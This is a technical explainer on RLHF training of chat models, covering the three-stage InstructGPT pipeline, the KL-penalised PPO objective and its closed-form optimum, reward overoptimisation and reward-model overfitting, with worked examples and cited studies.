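# Reward-model overfitting and the KL-regularised PPO objective in training small chat models

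## How a chat model is trained against a learned reward

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) and so writes text one token at a time. A chat model is a language model tuned to answer people's requests. One standard tuning method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare replies to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which reply they prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its replies get higher scores from the reward model.

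The reward model's scores are estimates based on a limited number of comparisons. If training optimises for them strongly enough, the language model drifts towards replies that read badly despite scoring well. To limit this drift, training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the model as it was before reinforcement learning. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, most RLHF implementations still used such a penalty as of 2026.

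### The three stages

Most later work follows the recipe that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used to turn the language model GPT-3 into the InstructGPT models (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). OpenAI made these models the default on its API in January 2022 (*Aligning language models to follow instructions*, 2022).

OpenAI illustrated the change with the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3, which had only learned to predict internet text, continued with more requests of the same kind, starting with one about the theory of gravity. That is a reasonable guess at what comes next on a web page. InstructGPT replied that people went to the moon, took pictures and sent them back for everyone to see (reply A). Reply B, invented for illustration, praises the child for asking and then describes rocket stages and docking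 in orbit for three paragraphs.

The first stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), starts with a pretrained language model and a set of prompts with human-written replies. Training raises the probability of each token in those replies. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts and a team of about 40 contractors. The resulting model answers the moon question instead of adding to a list of questions, but its replies still vary between attempts, some like A and some like B. The written examples show what a good reply looks like, but they contain no direct judgement that A is better than B.

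That judgement enters at the second stage, the training of the reward model. Labellers rank several replies to the same prompt instead of scoring each one, because people struggle to score replies consistently. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports this problem from early experiments. Ouyang and colleagues collected rankings for 33,000 prompts, showing labellers between four and nine replies per prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. They then took an SFT model, replaced the layer that outputs token probabilities with one that outputs a single number, and trained it to give the preferred reply in each pair the higher number.

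The difference between the reward model's scores for two replies is the predicted log-odds that a person will prefer the first to the second. For example, if reply A scores 1.5 and reply B scores 0.5, the model predicts a 73% chance that a labeller picks A. Adding the same constant to every score does not change these predictions. Once trained, the reward model can score any reply to any prompt without a person present, though not very precisely. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of labellers outside the group they were trained on about 70% of the time.

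The third stage, reinforcement learning, uses the SFT model, the reward model and a set of prompts without replies (31,000 for InstructGPT). The model writes a reply to the moon prompt, the reward model scores it, and a penalty for departing from the SFT model is subtracted from the score. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that limits the size of each update, then changes the model's weights. A reply that scores better than expected becomes more probable, and one that scores worse becomes less probable. If the scores are right, A becomes more probable and B less so. The result is the finished chat model. Labellers preferred the output of the InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to that of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

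Haque, Islam and Karray (2026), in *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, ran the same pipeline at a far smaller scale, taking five models of 70 to 410 million parameters through all three stages on three text datasets. They had no labellers, so they made the worse text in each pair by cutting a good text off mid-sentence, shuffling its sentences, or replacing it with a text that belonged to another prompt.

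| Stage | Goes in | Comes out | InstructGPT, 2022 | 70–410M models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Prompts with example replies | A model that answers | About 13,000 prompts | 10,000 examples per text collection |
| Reward modelling | Pairs of replies, one better than the other | A network that scores any reply | 33,000 prompts, 4–9 ranked replies each | Synthetic pairs, two passes over the data |
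| Reinforcement learning | Prompts alone, plus both networks | The chat model | 31,000 prompts | 250 steps of 32 replies |

### Policy, reference policy and KL divergence

In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its actions. Here the policy is the chat model in training, treated as a probability distribution over replies to a prompt. The reference policy is a frozen model, usually the SFT model, that the policy should stay close to. The two start out identical.

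The standard measure of how far they have moved apart is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a prompt *x*, a policy π and a reference π_ref, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_{y}\pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

where the sum runs over all possible replies *y*. In words, it is the average log-ratio of the policy's probability to the reference's, over replies that the policy itself produces. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

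Suppose A and B are the only possible replies to the moon prompt, and the reference gives each a probability of 0.5. After some training, the policy gives A 0.9 and B 0.1. The log-ratio is ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.588 for A and ln(0.1/0.5) = −1.609 for B. The KL divergence is the average log-ratio over the policy's replies, 0.9 × 0.588 − 0.1 × 1.609 = 0.368 nats. A policy that always gave A would have a divergence of ln 2 = 0.693 nats, the maximum for this reference. If the reference had instead given A a probability of 0.01, that same policy would have a divergence of ln 100 = 4.6 nats. KL divergence grows large when the policy puts its weight on replies that the reference almost never produces.

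KL divergence, often called "KL distance" in the field, is not a true distance, as Lambert points out. One reason is that the order of the two distributions matters. Swapping them in the 0.9/0.1 example gives 0.511 nats instead of 0.368.

Real chat models have too many possible replies to sum over, so training code samples replies from the policy and averages their log-ratios. A single sample's log-ratio can be negative, as B's is above, but the true average is never below zero. A reply's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios, so a 100-token reply that averages 0.05 nats per token has a log-ratio of 5 nats. A KL figure with no further label is the sum over the whole reply.

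### Two failures that are easy to confuse

The proxy reward is the score that training optimises. The gold reward is the better measure of quality that the proxy stands in for, such as careful human judgement of whether a six-year-old would follow the answer. Having people measure it at every training step is too expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model of 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 100,000 comparisons labelled by this larger model. They could then optimise against a proxy and measure both scores throughout training.

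In overoptimisation, the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward stalls or falls. This happens to the policy in the third stage of training. *Reward-model overfitting* happens a stage earlier, when the reward model fits chance patterns in its limited set of comparisons and so scores new replies wrongly. Its usual symptom is a loss (prediction error) that falls on the training comparisons but rises on comparisons kept out of training. Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward models overfit after a single pass over the data.

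Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, name the two problems separately and show how one can lead to the other, with an example that fits the moon prompt. Suppose A has a true reward of 1, while B and a third reply, C, each have a true reward of 0. Labellers compare A with B a thousand times, but A with C only once. Given these rewards, C has a 27% chance of winning its single comparison with A. If C wins, the reward model fits that comparison best by scoring C infinitely higher than A. A policy that then maximises the learned reward with no penalty will always answer with C. If the policy began by choosing among the three replies at random, its average true reward falls from one third to zero.

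In the same example, A wins the single comparison with probability 0.73. The reward model is then just as overfitted, because it treats as certain a preference that holds only 73% of the time, but the policy still settles on A, the best reply. A reward model can therefore overfit without causing overoptimisation. Overoptimisation is also avoided if nobody trains a policy against the overfitted model, or if training stops before the policy reaches the replies that the model scores wrongly.

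Overoptimisation can also happen without overfitting, and is then harder to notice. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a 2024 paper, lists two common explanations of overoptimisation. The first is that reinforcement learning keeps giving the reward model new replies to score, which may be unlike anything in its training data. The second is that the reward model may have learned a spurious correlation, for instance between length and quality. An ordinary held-out test is a poor check for the first problem. Its comparisons come from the same source as the training comparisons, so a reward model can pass the test and still be wrong about the replies the policy moves towards.

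In experiments by Gao and colleagues, overoptimisation appeared even though the labels contained no noise, since the reply with the higher gold score always won. In a side check, making four passes over the comparisons instead of one left the gold score unchanged, whereas a single pass over four times as much data improved it substantially, so repeated passes were evidently not the problem there. Overfitting could still have contributed, because a finite sample of replies contains chance patterns even when every label is correct.

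Sometimes the labels are at fault. Ziegler and colleagues used 60,000 comparisons to train summarisation models that they called "smart copiers" because they copied whole sentences from the article. Labellers preferred these summaries even to human-written ones. The researchers suspected that some labellers were checking for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy. A reward model could reproduce that habit without overfitting, and the policy would still learn behaviour the researchers had not intended.

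### What counts as small, and why people use small models

There is no agreed size limit for a small model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, defines small models as those that run on consumer machines, phones and other edge devices. *Less Is More* (2026) puts the usual limit at 3 billion parameters, and *Beyond Fluent Generation* (2026) cites a survey of models with 100 million to 5 billion parameters. A range of about 70 million to 7 billion covers all of these, as well as the 7-billion-parameter models on which academic groups have done much of their PPO work.

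Much of the interest in small models comes from how little memory they need. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) estimates that, at 16 bits per parameter, the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model fill 14 GB and those of a half-billion-parameter model 1 GB. With weights compressed to 4 bits, the 0.3-billion-parameter model in the *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) ran on a tablet with peak memory use of 228 MB. Running a model on the device also avoids the delay, the need for a connection and the loss of privacy that come with sending text to a remote server.

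For researchers, the memory and compute needed for training matter more. *Efficient RLHF* (2023) describes the four networks that PPO needs at a minimum, which are the policy, the reference, the reward model and a value model that estimates how well a reply will score. At 16 bits per parameter, four copies of a 7-billion-parameter model take 56 GB and four copies of a 410-million-parameter model take about 3 GB, before the extra memory that training needs. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, narrows this gap. *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023) used it to run the PPO stage for a 7-billion-parameter model on two A100 data-centre GPUs instead of eight. Haque and colleagues needed two workstation GPUs and about 16 GPU-hours for their experiments. With requirements that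 small, a group can repeat a run that went wrong and find out why.

### Where the method came from

The practice of rewarding a model while keeping it close to a frozen copy of itself predates chat models. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a network to predict the next note of a melody, froze one copy, and tuned another to follow rules of music theory, penalising its KL divergence from the frozen copy. They also applied the method to strings that describe molecules. The method came from KL control, a branch of control theory, and suited hand-written rewards because these are incomplete, so the model should keep most of what it had learned from data. Ziegler and colleagues replaced the hand-written reward with one learned from human comparisons and applied it to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a small model by today's standards. With 5,000 comparisons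 per task, raters preferred the tuned model's text to the untuned model's at least 86% of the time on two tests of style. InstructGPT extended the method to a wide range of requests, and ChatGPT followed later in 2022. The method is still used in small-scale training. *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models* (2026) describes tuning a Mistral model using PPO with LoRA, with four prompts per update and a frozen copy of the starting model as the reference.

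## The objective: reward minus a penalty for moving away

Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy to increase a single number. In RLHF that number is the expected score from the reward model, minus the KL divergence from the reference policy multiplied by a coefficient β:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[\,r(x,y)\,]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

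Here *r*(*x*, *y*) is the reward model's score for reply *y* to prompt *x*. The KL coefficient β is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat of divergence.

Because KL divergence is an average of log-ratios, training code can charge each sampled reply separately. Ziegler and colleagues subtracted this charge from the reward model's score for each reply, which left PPO to maximise

$$r(x,y)-\beta\,\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

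The difference in brackets is the reply's log-ratio. At β = 0.1, the value they used for summarising news articles, a reply with a log-ratio of 5 nats loses 0.5 from its score. If the policy gives a reply a lower probability than the reference does, the log-ratio is negative and the reply's score goes up.

The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every score has the same effect on the best policy as halving β. Ziegler and colleagues therefore rescaled their reward model's scores to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference model's replies. Adding a constant to every score does not change the best policy.

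### What the penalty is for, and what happens without it

Ziegler and colleagues give three purposes for the penalty. It keeps the policy's output varied, as an entropy bonus (an extra reward for randomness) would. It also keeps that output close to the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are valid. In their two style tasks, it was also part of the task, because labellers judged only whether a continuation was happy or vividly descriptive, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep it coherent and on topic.

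They also show what a policy produces without the penalty. The policy had to continue excerpts from books, and its reward was a sentiment classifier's log-odds that the text was positive. On both tries for each of three excerpts, the tuned model wrote "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" Its output had a mean score of about +8, which corresponds to a 99.97% probability of positive sentiment. The reward came directly from the classifier, so the failure did not depend on a reward model overfitting a set of comparisons. The classifier was trained on Amazon reviews, which presumably contain few strings like this one.

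Replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus did not help. The output varied more, but it was still gibberish ("Love this ride instantly tightly") and reached the same score. A worked example in *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that an entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty whose reference gives every possible string the same probability. Such a penalty does not favour English over gibberish, so the protection comes from using a language model as the reference.

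Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that even a perfect reward would not remove the problem entirely. With no penalty, the best policy always gives the single highest-scoring reply, because putting probability on any other reply lowers the average reward. They accept that there is a case for caring only about the best output in translation or summarisation, but argue that even there a full distribution makes it possible to measure the model's uncertainty, and that the single most probable output is often poor.

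### The best policy has a closed form

For a given prompt, the policy that maximises the objective is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Each reply's new probability is its probability under the reference multiplied by exp(reward/β), then divided by the total *Z* so that the probabilities sum to one. Recent papers, such as *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026), call the result a tilted distribution.

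The proof needs only the fact that KL divergence is never negative, and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. Taking logarithms in the formula for π* and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Substituting this into the objective for one prompt makes the reference's probabilities cancel:

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

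The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when the policy equals π*. Dymetman's derivation uses the same fact and also requires *Z* to be finite, which always holds when the number of possible replies is finite. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, derives the same formula with Lagrange multipliers.

The rewritten objective also shows how much a policy can still gain. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) points out that any policy falls short of the best objective value by β times its KL divergence from π*. The penalty instead uses the policy's KL divergence from the reference.

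When β is very large, π* barely differs from the reference. As β approaches zero, π* concentrates on the highest-scoring replies that the reference can produce. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that if several replies tie for the highest score, the objective has many equally good solutions without a penalty but exactly one solution for any β above zero. If the reference gives a reply zero probability, π* does too at every β.

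The term containing *Z* in the solved-for reward cancels when we take the difference between the rewards of two replies to the same prompt. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative to PPO, uses this cancellation to train the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

### Three replies to the moon prompt

An invented example shows how the formula behaves when the proxy is wrong about a rare reply. Suppose the reference model answers the moon prompt in one of three ways. Reply A, the short clear one, has probability 0.35, a proxy score of 1 and a true score of 1. Reply B, the long one about rocket stages, has probability 0.64 and scores 0 on both. Reply D praises the child throughout and never mentions the moon. It has probability 0.01 and a true score of −1, but a proxy score of 3.

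At β = 1, the formula multiplies B's probability by 1, A's by e = 2.72 and D's by e³ = 20.1. The products are 0.64, 0.951 and 0.201, which add up to 1.792. Dividing each by that total gives probabilities of 0.357, 0.531 and 0.112. The other rows come from the same steps.

| | B | A | D | KL (nats) | Expected proxy score | Expected true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.640 | 0.350 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
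| β = 2 | 0.507 | 0.457 | 0.036 | 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| β = 1 | 0.357 | 0.531 | 0.112 | 0.28 | 0.87 | 0.42 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.088 | 0.356 | 0.556 | 2.06 | 2.02 | −0.20 |

The proxy score rises from each row to the next. The true score peaks at about 0.44 near β = 1.3, and below about β = 0.79 the policy is worse than the untrained reference. At first the gain comes mostly from moving probability from B to A, which the proxy ranks correctly. Probability then shifts to D, because the exponential gives more weight to D's higher proxy score as β falls. The reference gives D one thirty-fifth of A's probability, but D's proxy score is 2 points higher, so D becomes more likely than A once β is below 0.56.

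A held-out test would barely detect the proxy's mistake about D, because about 96% of the pairs of different replies drawn from the reference compare A with B, which the proxy ranks correctly. The penalty discourages D, but it would discourage an equally rare good reply just as much. Measurements on real models, covered in a later section, also show true quality rising and then falling.

### Reading the optimum as a Bayesian update

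The formula for π* has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the strength of the evidence and renormalises. Korbak and colleagues treat the reference as the prior, exp(reward/β) as the evidence, and the best policy as the posterior. In the moon example, the prior odds of A against B are 0.35 to 0.64, or 0.55. At β = 1 the evidence multiplies these odds by 2.72, giving posterior odds of 1.49.

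The reading is exact when the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive and β = 1. In that case, π* is the reference's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive. The derivation needs rewards that are never positive, because a probability cannot exceed 1. If the scores have an upper limit, subtracting a constant from all of them can ensure this.

This interpretation fits a reward model trained on comparisons less exactly, because the model's scores are not the log-probability of any particular event and the designer is free to choose β. Moving from β = 1 to β = 0.5 squares the evidence term, as if a second, independent judge had given the same scores. But this uses the same reward model's scores twice, so its mistake about D also counts twice.

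Korbak and colleagues think the main benefit of this view is that it distinguishes choosing a bad target distribution from failing to reach the target. The row for β = 0.5 shows a bad target, since even a perfect optimiser would end up with a true score of −0.20. They also admit that the view offers limited guidance on choosing settings such as β. It also did not explain a pattern in RLHF experiments, in which the expected reward grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence.

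### Turning β into a KL budget

That square root follows, at least at the optimum, if we assume that the scores of the reference model's replies to a prompt have a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Multiplying this density by exp(r/β) and renormalising gives another Gaussian with the same standard deviation and a mean of μ + σ²/β, so the expected reward rises by σ²/β.

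To find the KL divergence, note that the log-ratio of π* to the reference is r/β − log *Z*. For a Gaussian variable *Y*, the average of exp(*Y*) is the exponential of its mean plus half its variance, an identity that *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* (2026) uses in a similar derivation. So log *Z* = μ/β + σ²/(2β²), and averaging the log-ratio over the policy's replies gives

$$\mathrm{KL}=\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mu+\frac{\sigma^2}{\beta}\Big)-\frac{\mu}{\beta}-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta^2}=\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta^2},\qquad \text{gain}=\frac{\sigma^2}{\beta}=\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$$

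Halving β doubles the gain but quadruples the divergence. Ziegler and colleagues aimed for a divergence of 6 nats in their descriptive-writing task. With σ = 1, this corresponds to β = 1/√12, or about 0.29, and a gain of 3.46 standard deviations. Fewer than one in 3,000 of the reference model's replies would score as high as the tuned policy's average reply.

Mroueh (2024) proves in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that no algorithm can beat this square-root limit if the reference's scores have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. Heavier tails allow larger gains. In the moon example, the scores have a standard deviation of 0.54, for which the Gaussian formula predicts 0.59 nats at β = 0.5. The true figure is 2.06 nats, because D is far more extreme than expected from a Gaussian with that spread.

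The formula suggests two ways to set up training. One is to fix β and accept whatever divergence results. The other is to fix a KL budget and find the policy with the most reward inside it. At the optimum these are the same problem. Take the best policy for some β, and let *K* be its divergence. If another policy earned more reward with a divergence of *K* or less, it would also have a higher value of the penalised objective, which is impossible. Mroueh gives the matching result in the other direction, that the best policy for a given budget is the tilted distribution whose β makes the divergence equal to the budget. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) proves that the optimum's divergence never falls as β is lowered, so a tighter budget always means an equal or higher β. (Several of these papers write the penalty as 1/β, so their β rises where this one falls.)

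The budget in this equivalence is an average over prompts. β is the same for every prompt, but the policy moves further on prompts where the scores are more spread out. At β = 0.29, a prompt with σ = 1 has a divergence of 6 nats at the optimum, and a prompt with σ = 0.5 has 1.5.

A poor proxy also does unusually little harm in the Gaussian case. If the true and proxy rewards are jointly Gaussian, the expected true score changes in proportion to 1/β, so optimising a positively correlated proxy keeps raising the true score however small β becomes. *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* finds that the policy tilted by the proxy is then closer to the ideal policy than the reference was. Its divergence from the ideal is 1 − R² times the reference's, where R² is the share of the variance in true reward that the proxy captures. A fall in true score like the one in the moon example requires errors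 that this model leaves out, such as a rare reply with a badly inflated proxy score.

### How close PPO comes to the optimum

Nobody can compute *Z* exactly for a real chat model. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows more than 10¹¹² possible strings even for the 24-token continuations in the sentiment task. PPO approaches π* through repeated small updates, and the network may be unable to represent π* exactly.

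Ziegler and colleagues measured how far PPO's policies remained from the optimum on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, again with the sentiment classifier as the reward. To estimate the optimum, they sampled many continuations from the reference and weighted each by exp(reward/β). They repeated this for different values of β to plot a curve of the highest reward available at each KL divergence. After 2 million training continuations, the number used in their main experiments, PPO's policies were still significantly below the curve. Further training largely closed the gap.

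The estimate works only at modest divergences, because the reference model rarely produces the replies that an optimal policy far from it would mostly give. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the same reweighting with 8,192 sampled replies per prompt. A sample of that size cannot represent a divergence above ln 8,192, or 9.0 nats. Ziegler and colleagues' policies kept earning more reward at divergences beyond the range the researchers could check.

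The gap explains why fixing β and fixing a KL budget give different results in practice. Part of the divergence of a policy below the curve comes from changes that added little reward, so neither β nor the measured KL can be calculated from the other alone. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended with quite different KL divergences. The optimum for a given β is unique, so those runs cannot all have reached it. Because such models were hard to compare, in some experiments they adjusted β automatically during training to hold the divergence at a target.

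A low fixed β can also put the optimum much farther from the reference than training will take the policy. For summaries of Reddit posts, Ziegler and colleagues used β = 0.03. With Gaussian scores and σ = 1, the optimum would be 556 nats from the reference and 33 standard deviations above the reference's mean score. Real scores are very unlikely to stay Gaussian that far out, and a policy would probably stop well short anyway. Its final divergence then depends heavily on the learning rate and the number of updates. This matters for small-scale work, where runs can be very short. Each PPO run by Haque and colleagues used 8,000 replies, and the 124-million-parameter model was still short of its optimum after 250 times as many.

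## How the reward model overfits its comparisons

If the reward model overrates a reply by 2 points, the formula for π* multiplies that reply's odds relative to any other reply by e² (about 7.4) at β = 1 and by e⁴ (about 55) at β = 0.5. Lambert lists several sources of such mistakes, including approximation error, where the reward model cannot fit people's preferences, and estimation error, where it overfits the comparisons it has. Labellers' shortcuts and unfamiliar replies also cause errors that more careful fitting does not remove.

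### What the loss fixes and what it leaves free

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, published in 1952. It gives each item a positive strength *p* and sets the probability that item *i* beats item *j* to *p_i*/(*p_i* + *p_j*). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score *r* makes this probability depend only on the difference between the scores. The loss for one comparison is then

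$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(d)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

where *y_w* is the reply the labeller preferred and *y_l* the other one. Zhao describes this training as logistic regression on score differences.

Replies A and B to the moon prompt scored 1.5 and 0.5, which gave A a 73.1% chance of winning. The loss is −ln 0.731 = 0.313 if the labeller picks A and −ln 0.269 = 1.313 if the labeller picks B. If the labeller picks A, the update raises A's score and lowers B's, with a gradient proportional to 1 − 0.731 = 0.269. The gradient shrinks as A's lead grows, but it never reaches zero.

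Adding a constant to both scores leaves these losses unchanged, and the constant can differ from prompt to prompt because labellers never compare replies to different prompts. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) trained 2.8-billion-parameter reward models on the same comparisons with four random seeds. The models' mean score on validation summaries had a standard deviation of 2.4 points across seeds, while their accuracy varied by only 0.3 percentage points.

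Adding a constant to every reward-model score does not change the best policy, but it can cause problems when training code mixes learned scores with fixed ones. Ziegler and colleagues gave a score of −1 to any summary without a line break in the right place. That is a severe penalty if ordinary summaries score around 5, but a bonus if they score around −5. Recentring the learned scores around a known value avoids this problem.

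Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) documents how the original code normalised reward scores. The code samples replies from the frozen reference model, measures the mean and standard deviation of their raw scores, then subtracts that mean from every score and divides by the standard deviation. With a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, a raw score of 7 becomes 1.5. The code does this before and after reward-model training. Huang and colleagues shifted the scores without rescaling them, so that human-written summaries averaged zero.

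Rescaling sets a consistent scale for the reward relative to β, but the scores are then no longer log-odds. In the example with a standard deviation of 2, a rescaled difference of 1 corresponds to a raw difference of 2, which gives an 88% chance of winning instead of 73%. Shifting the scores for all prompts by the same amount also doesn't remove any offsets between prompts.

### Few comparisons, noisy labels, many parameters

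For their style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues trained a reward model with 774 million parameters on as few as 5,000 human choices, or about 155,000 parameters per choice. Each choice was among four continuations, so it carried at most 2 bits of information. A network of that size has ample room to memorise all the answers, which total at most 10,000 bits. Their loss is the four-way version of Bradley–Terry and reduces to the formula above when there are two options.

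The loss also favours memorising. Suppose 73.1% of labellers prefer A to B, but the training data contain only one comparison of the two, which A won. The table shows what happens as training pushes their scores apart.

| Score of A minus score of B | Loss on the training comparison | Average loss on new labellers' choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 0.582 |
| 3 | 0.049 | 0.855 |
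| 5 | 0.007 | 1.351 |

The training loss keeps falling, but the loss on new choices is lowest at a score difference of 1. By a difference of 3, it is higher than that of a model that scores both replies equally. Accuracy on new choices stays at 73.1% in each of the last three rows because it depends only on which reply scores higher. The loss on new choices therefore reflects overconfidence that accuracy does not measure. This overconfidence affects PPO because PPO uses the size of the scores as well as their order.

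Human labels for this kind of task are very noisy. Ziegler and colleagues sent 5% of their queries to five labellers each. Pairs of labellers agreed on the best of four options 38% of the time for positive sentiment and 46% of the time for summaries of Reddit posts, where random choices would agree 25% of the time. Two of the researchers, labelling 100 of these queries per task, agreed with each other 62% and 61% of the time. (In the main text, the researchers present 38% and 46% as their own agreement with the labellers. The fuller breakdown in their appendix puts that agreement at 44% and 38%.)

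A simple model gives an estimate of how often a single label is wrong. Suppose one option is the best, each labeller picks it with probability *p*, and those who miss it pick at random among the other three. Two labellers then agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)²/3. Agreement of 38% implies *p* = 0.56, and 46% implies *p* = 0.65. On these assumptions, 35% to 44% of the labels are wrong.

Label smoothing limits how confident the model can become from one label. It treats each label as wrong with a small probability ε, which adds ε times the score difference to the loss. The loss then reaches its minimum at a difference of ln((1 − ε)/ε), or 2.2 for ε = 0.1, so training no longer pushes the scores apart without limit. *GRAM (2025)* reports that smoothing was critical for its reward models, although earlier results with language models had been discouraging.

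*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II (2024)* reports that training on the 20% of pairs with the weakest preferences significantly worsened test-set results, and that both smoothing and flipping suspect labels helped. On pairs with very strong preferences, training loss quickly fell to zero and the model learned surface patterns. Zhu and colleagues instead adjust the labels after each pass using the model's own predictions, so that rarely compared pairs have little influence. *ResponseRank (2025)* uses agreement between annotators to measure how strong each preference is, and matched ordinary Bradley–Terry training on a standard benchmark with about 30% fewer pairs.

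### One pass, or more

The simplest protection against overfitting is to stop training early. Ziegler and colleagues made a single pass over their labels, with a learning rate that fell to zero by the end. Huang and colleagues did the same with 92,858 pairs.

More recent results make one pass look like a cautious default. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained many reward models for *RewardBench 2* and tested them on 1,865 new prompts. Eight of their 18 best models, one for each combination of base model and training data, had made two passes. Several models with more than one pass also worked well in PPO. In *ResponseRank*, two passes gave better accuracy on held-out comparisons from the training dataset, while three gave better results on a separate public benchmark. Most of the gain from the third pass came from one category, which tests whether a reply sticks to the prompt. Haque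 and colleagues also chose two passes for their models of 70 to 410 million parameters, and limited training to avoid brittle reward patterns. A small project can choose the number of passes for its own data by tracking held-out loss during each pass.

Ziegler and colleagues tried several times to combine the reward model and the policy in a single network with two outputs. This could have saved memory and let the two share computation, and they hoped that policy training would strengthen the reward model and make it harder to exploit. But they had at most 60,000 labels for the reward model and 2 million training episodes (each a prompt and a sampled reply) for the policy, or 33 episodes per label. To keep the network good at both tasks, they had to go over the labels many times. The reward model overfitted, so they went back to separate networks.

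*HAF-RM (2024)* describes a milder version of the problem. Adding a policy loss with a tenth of the usual weight let a reward model reach the same training loss in a fraction of the time. The model also overfit sooner, so training needed early stopping.

### Scoring replies unlike the training comparisons

A reward model usually learns from replies that the reference model or other models wrote, then scores replies from a policy that is moving away from those examples. Haque and colleagues' synthetic pairs are an extreme case, because the worse text is truncated, shuffled or off-topic. A fluent policy seldom shuffles its sentences, so learning to spot shuffled text probably doesn't help much in choosing between two of its replies.

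In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the effect with a 2.8-billion-parameter policy. They trained reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own replies and replies from a public dataset, and used another reward model to provide the gold labels.

| Share of prompts with the policy's own replies | Accuracy on the policy's replies | Accuracy on the dataset's replies |
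|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% |

The first reward model would score highest on an ordinary held-out test, but it was the least accurate on replies from the policy it had to train. Using the policy's own replies for half the prompts recovered most of the lost accuracy and barely lowered accuracy on the dataset. These figures are for the policy before reinforcement learning, and further training would move it away from the replies in every mixture.

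Ziegler and colleagues collected labels during PPO to try to keep the reward model up to date as the policy changed. They scheduled half of these labels for the first 29% of episodes and paused PPO whenever the labellers fell behind. They trained the reward model once before PPO and retrained it 19 times at evenly spaced label counts. Each retraining started from the pretrained language model with a new output layer and made one pass over all the labels collected so far, so no single reward model was trained on the same label twice.

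Training the policy online brought no benefit for the style tasks. With 5,000 labels, people preferred the policy trained offline, on labels for the original model's text only, about half the time. For summaries, Ziegler and colleagues found that people preferred the online policy 64% of the time for Reddit posts and 65% of the time for news articles. These figures are based on 1,024 articles with three labellers each, and both policies were trained with 60,000 labels.

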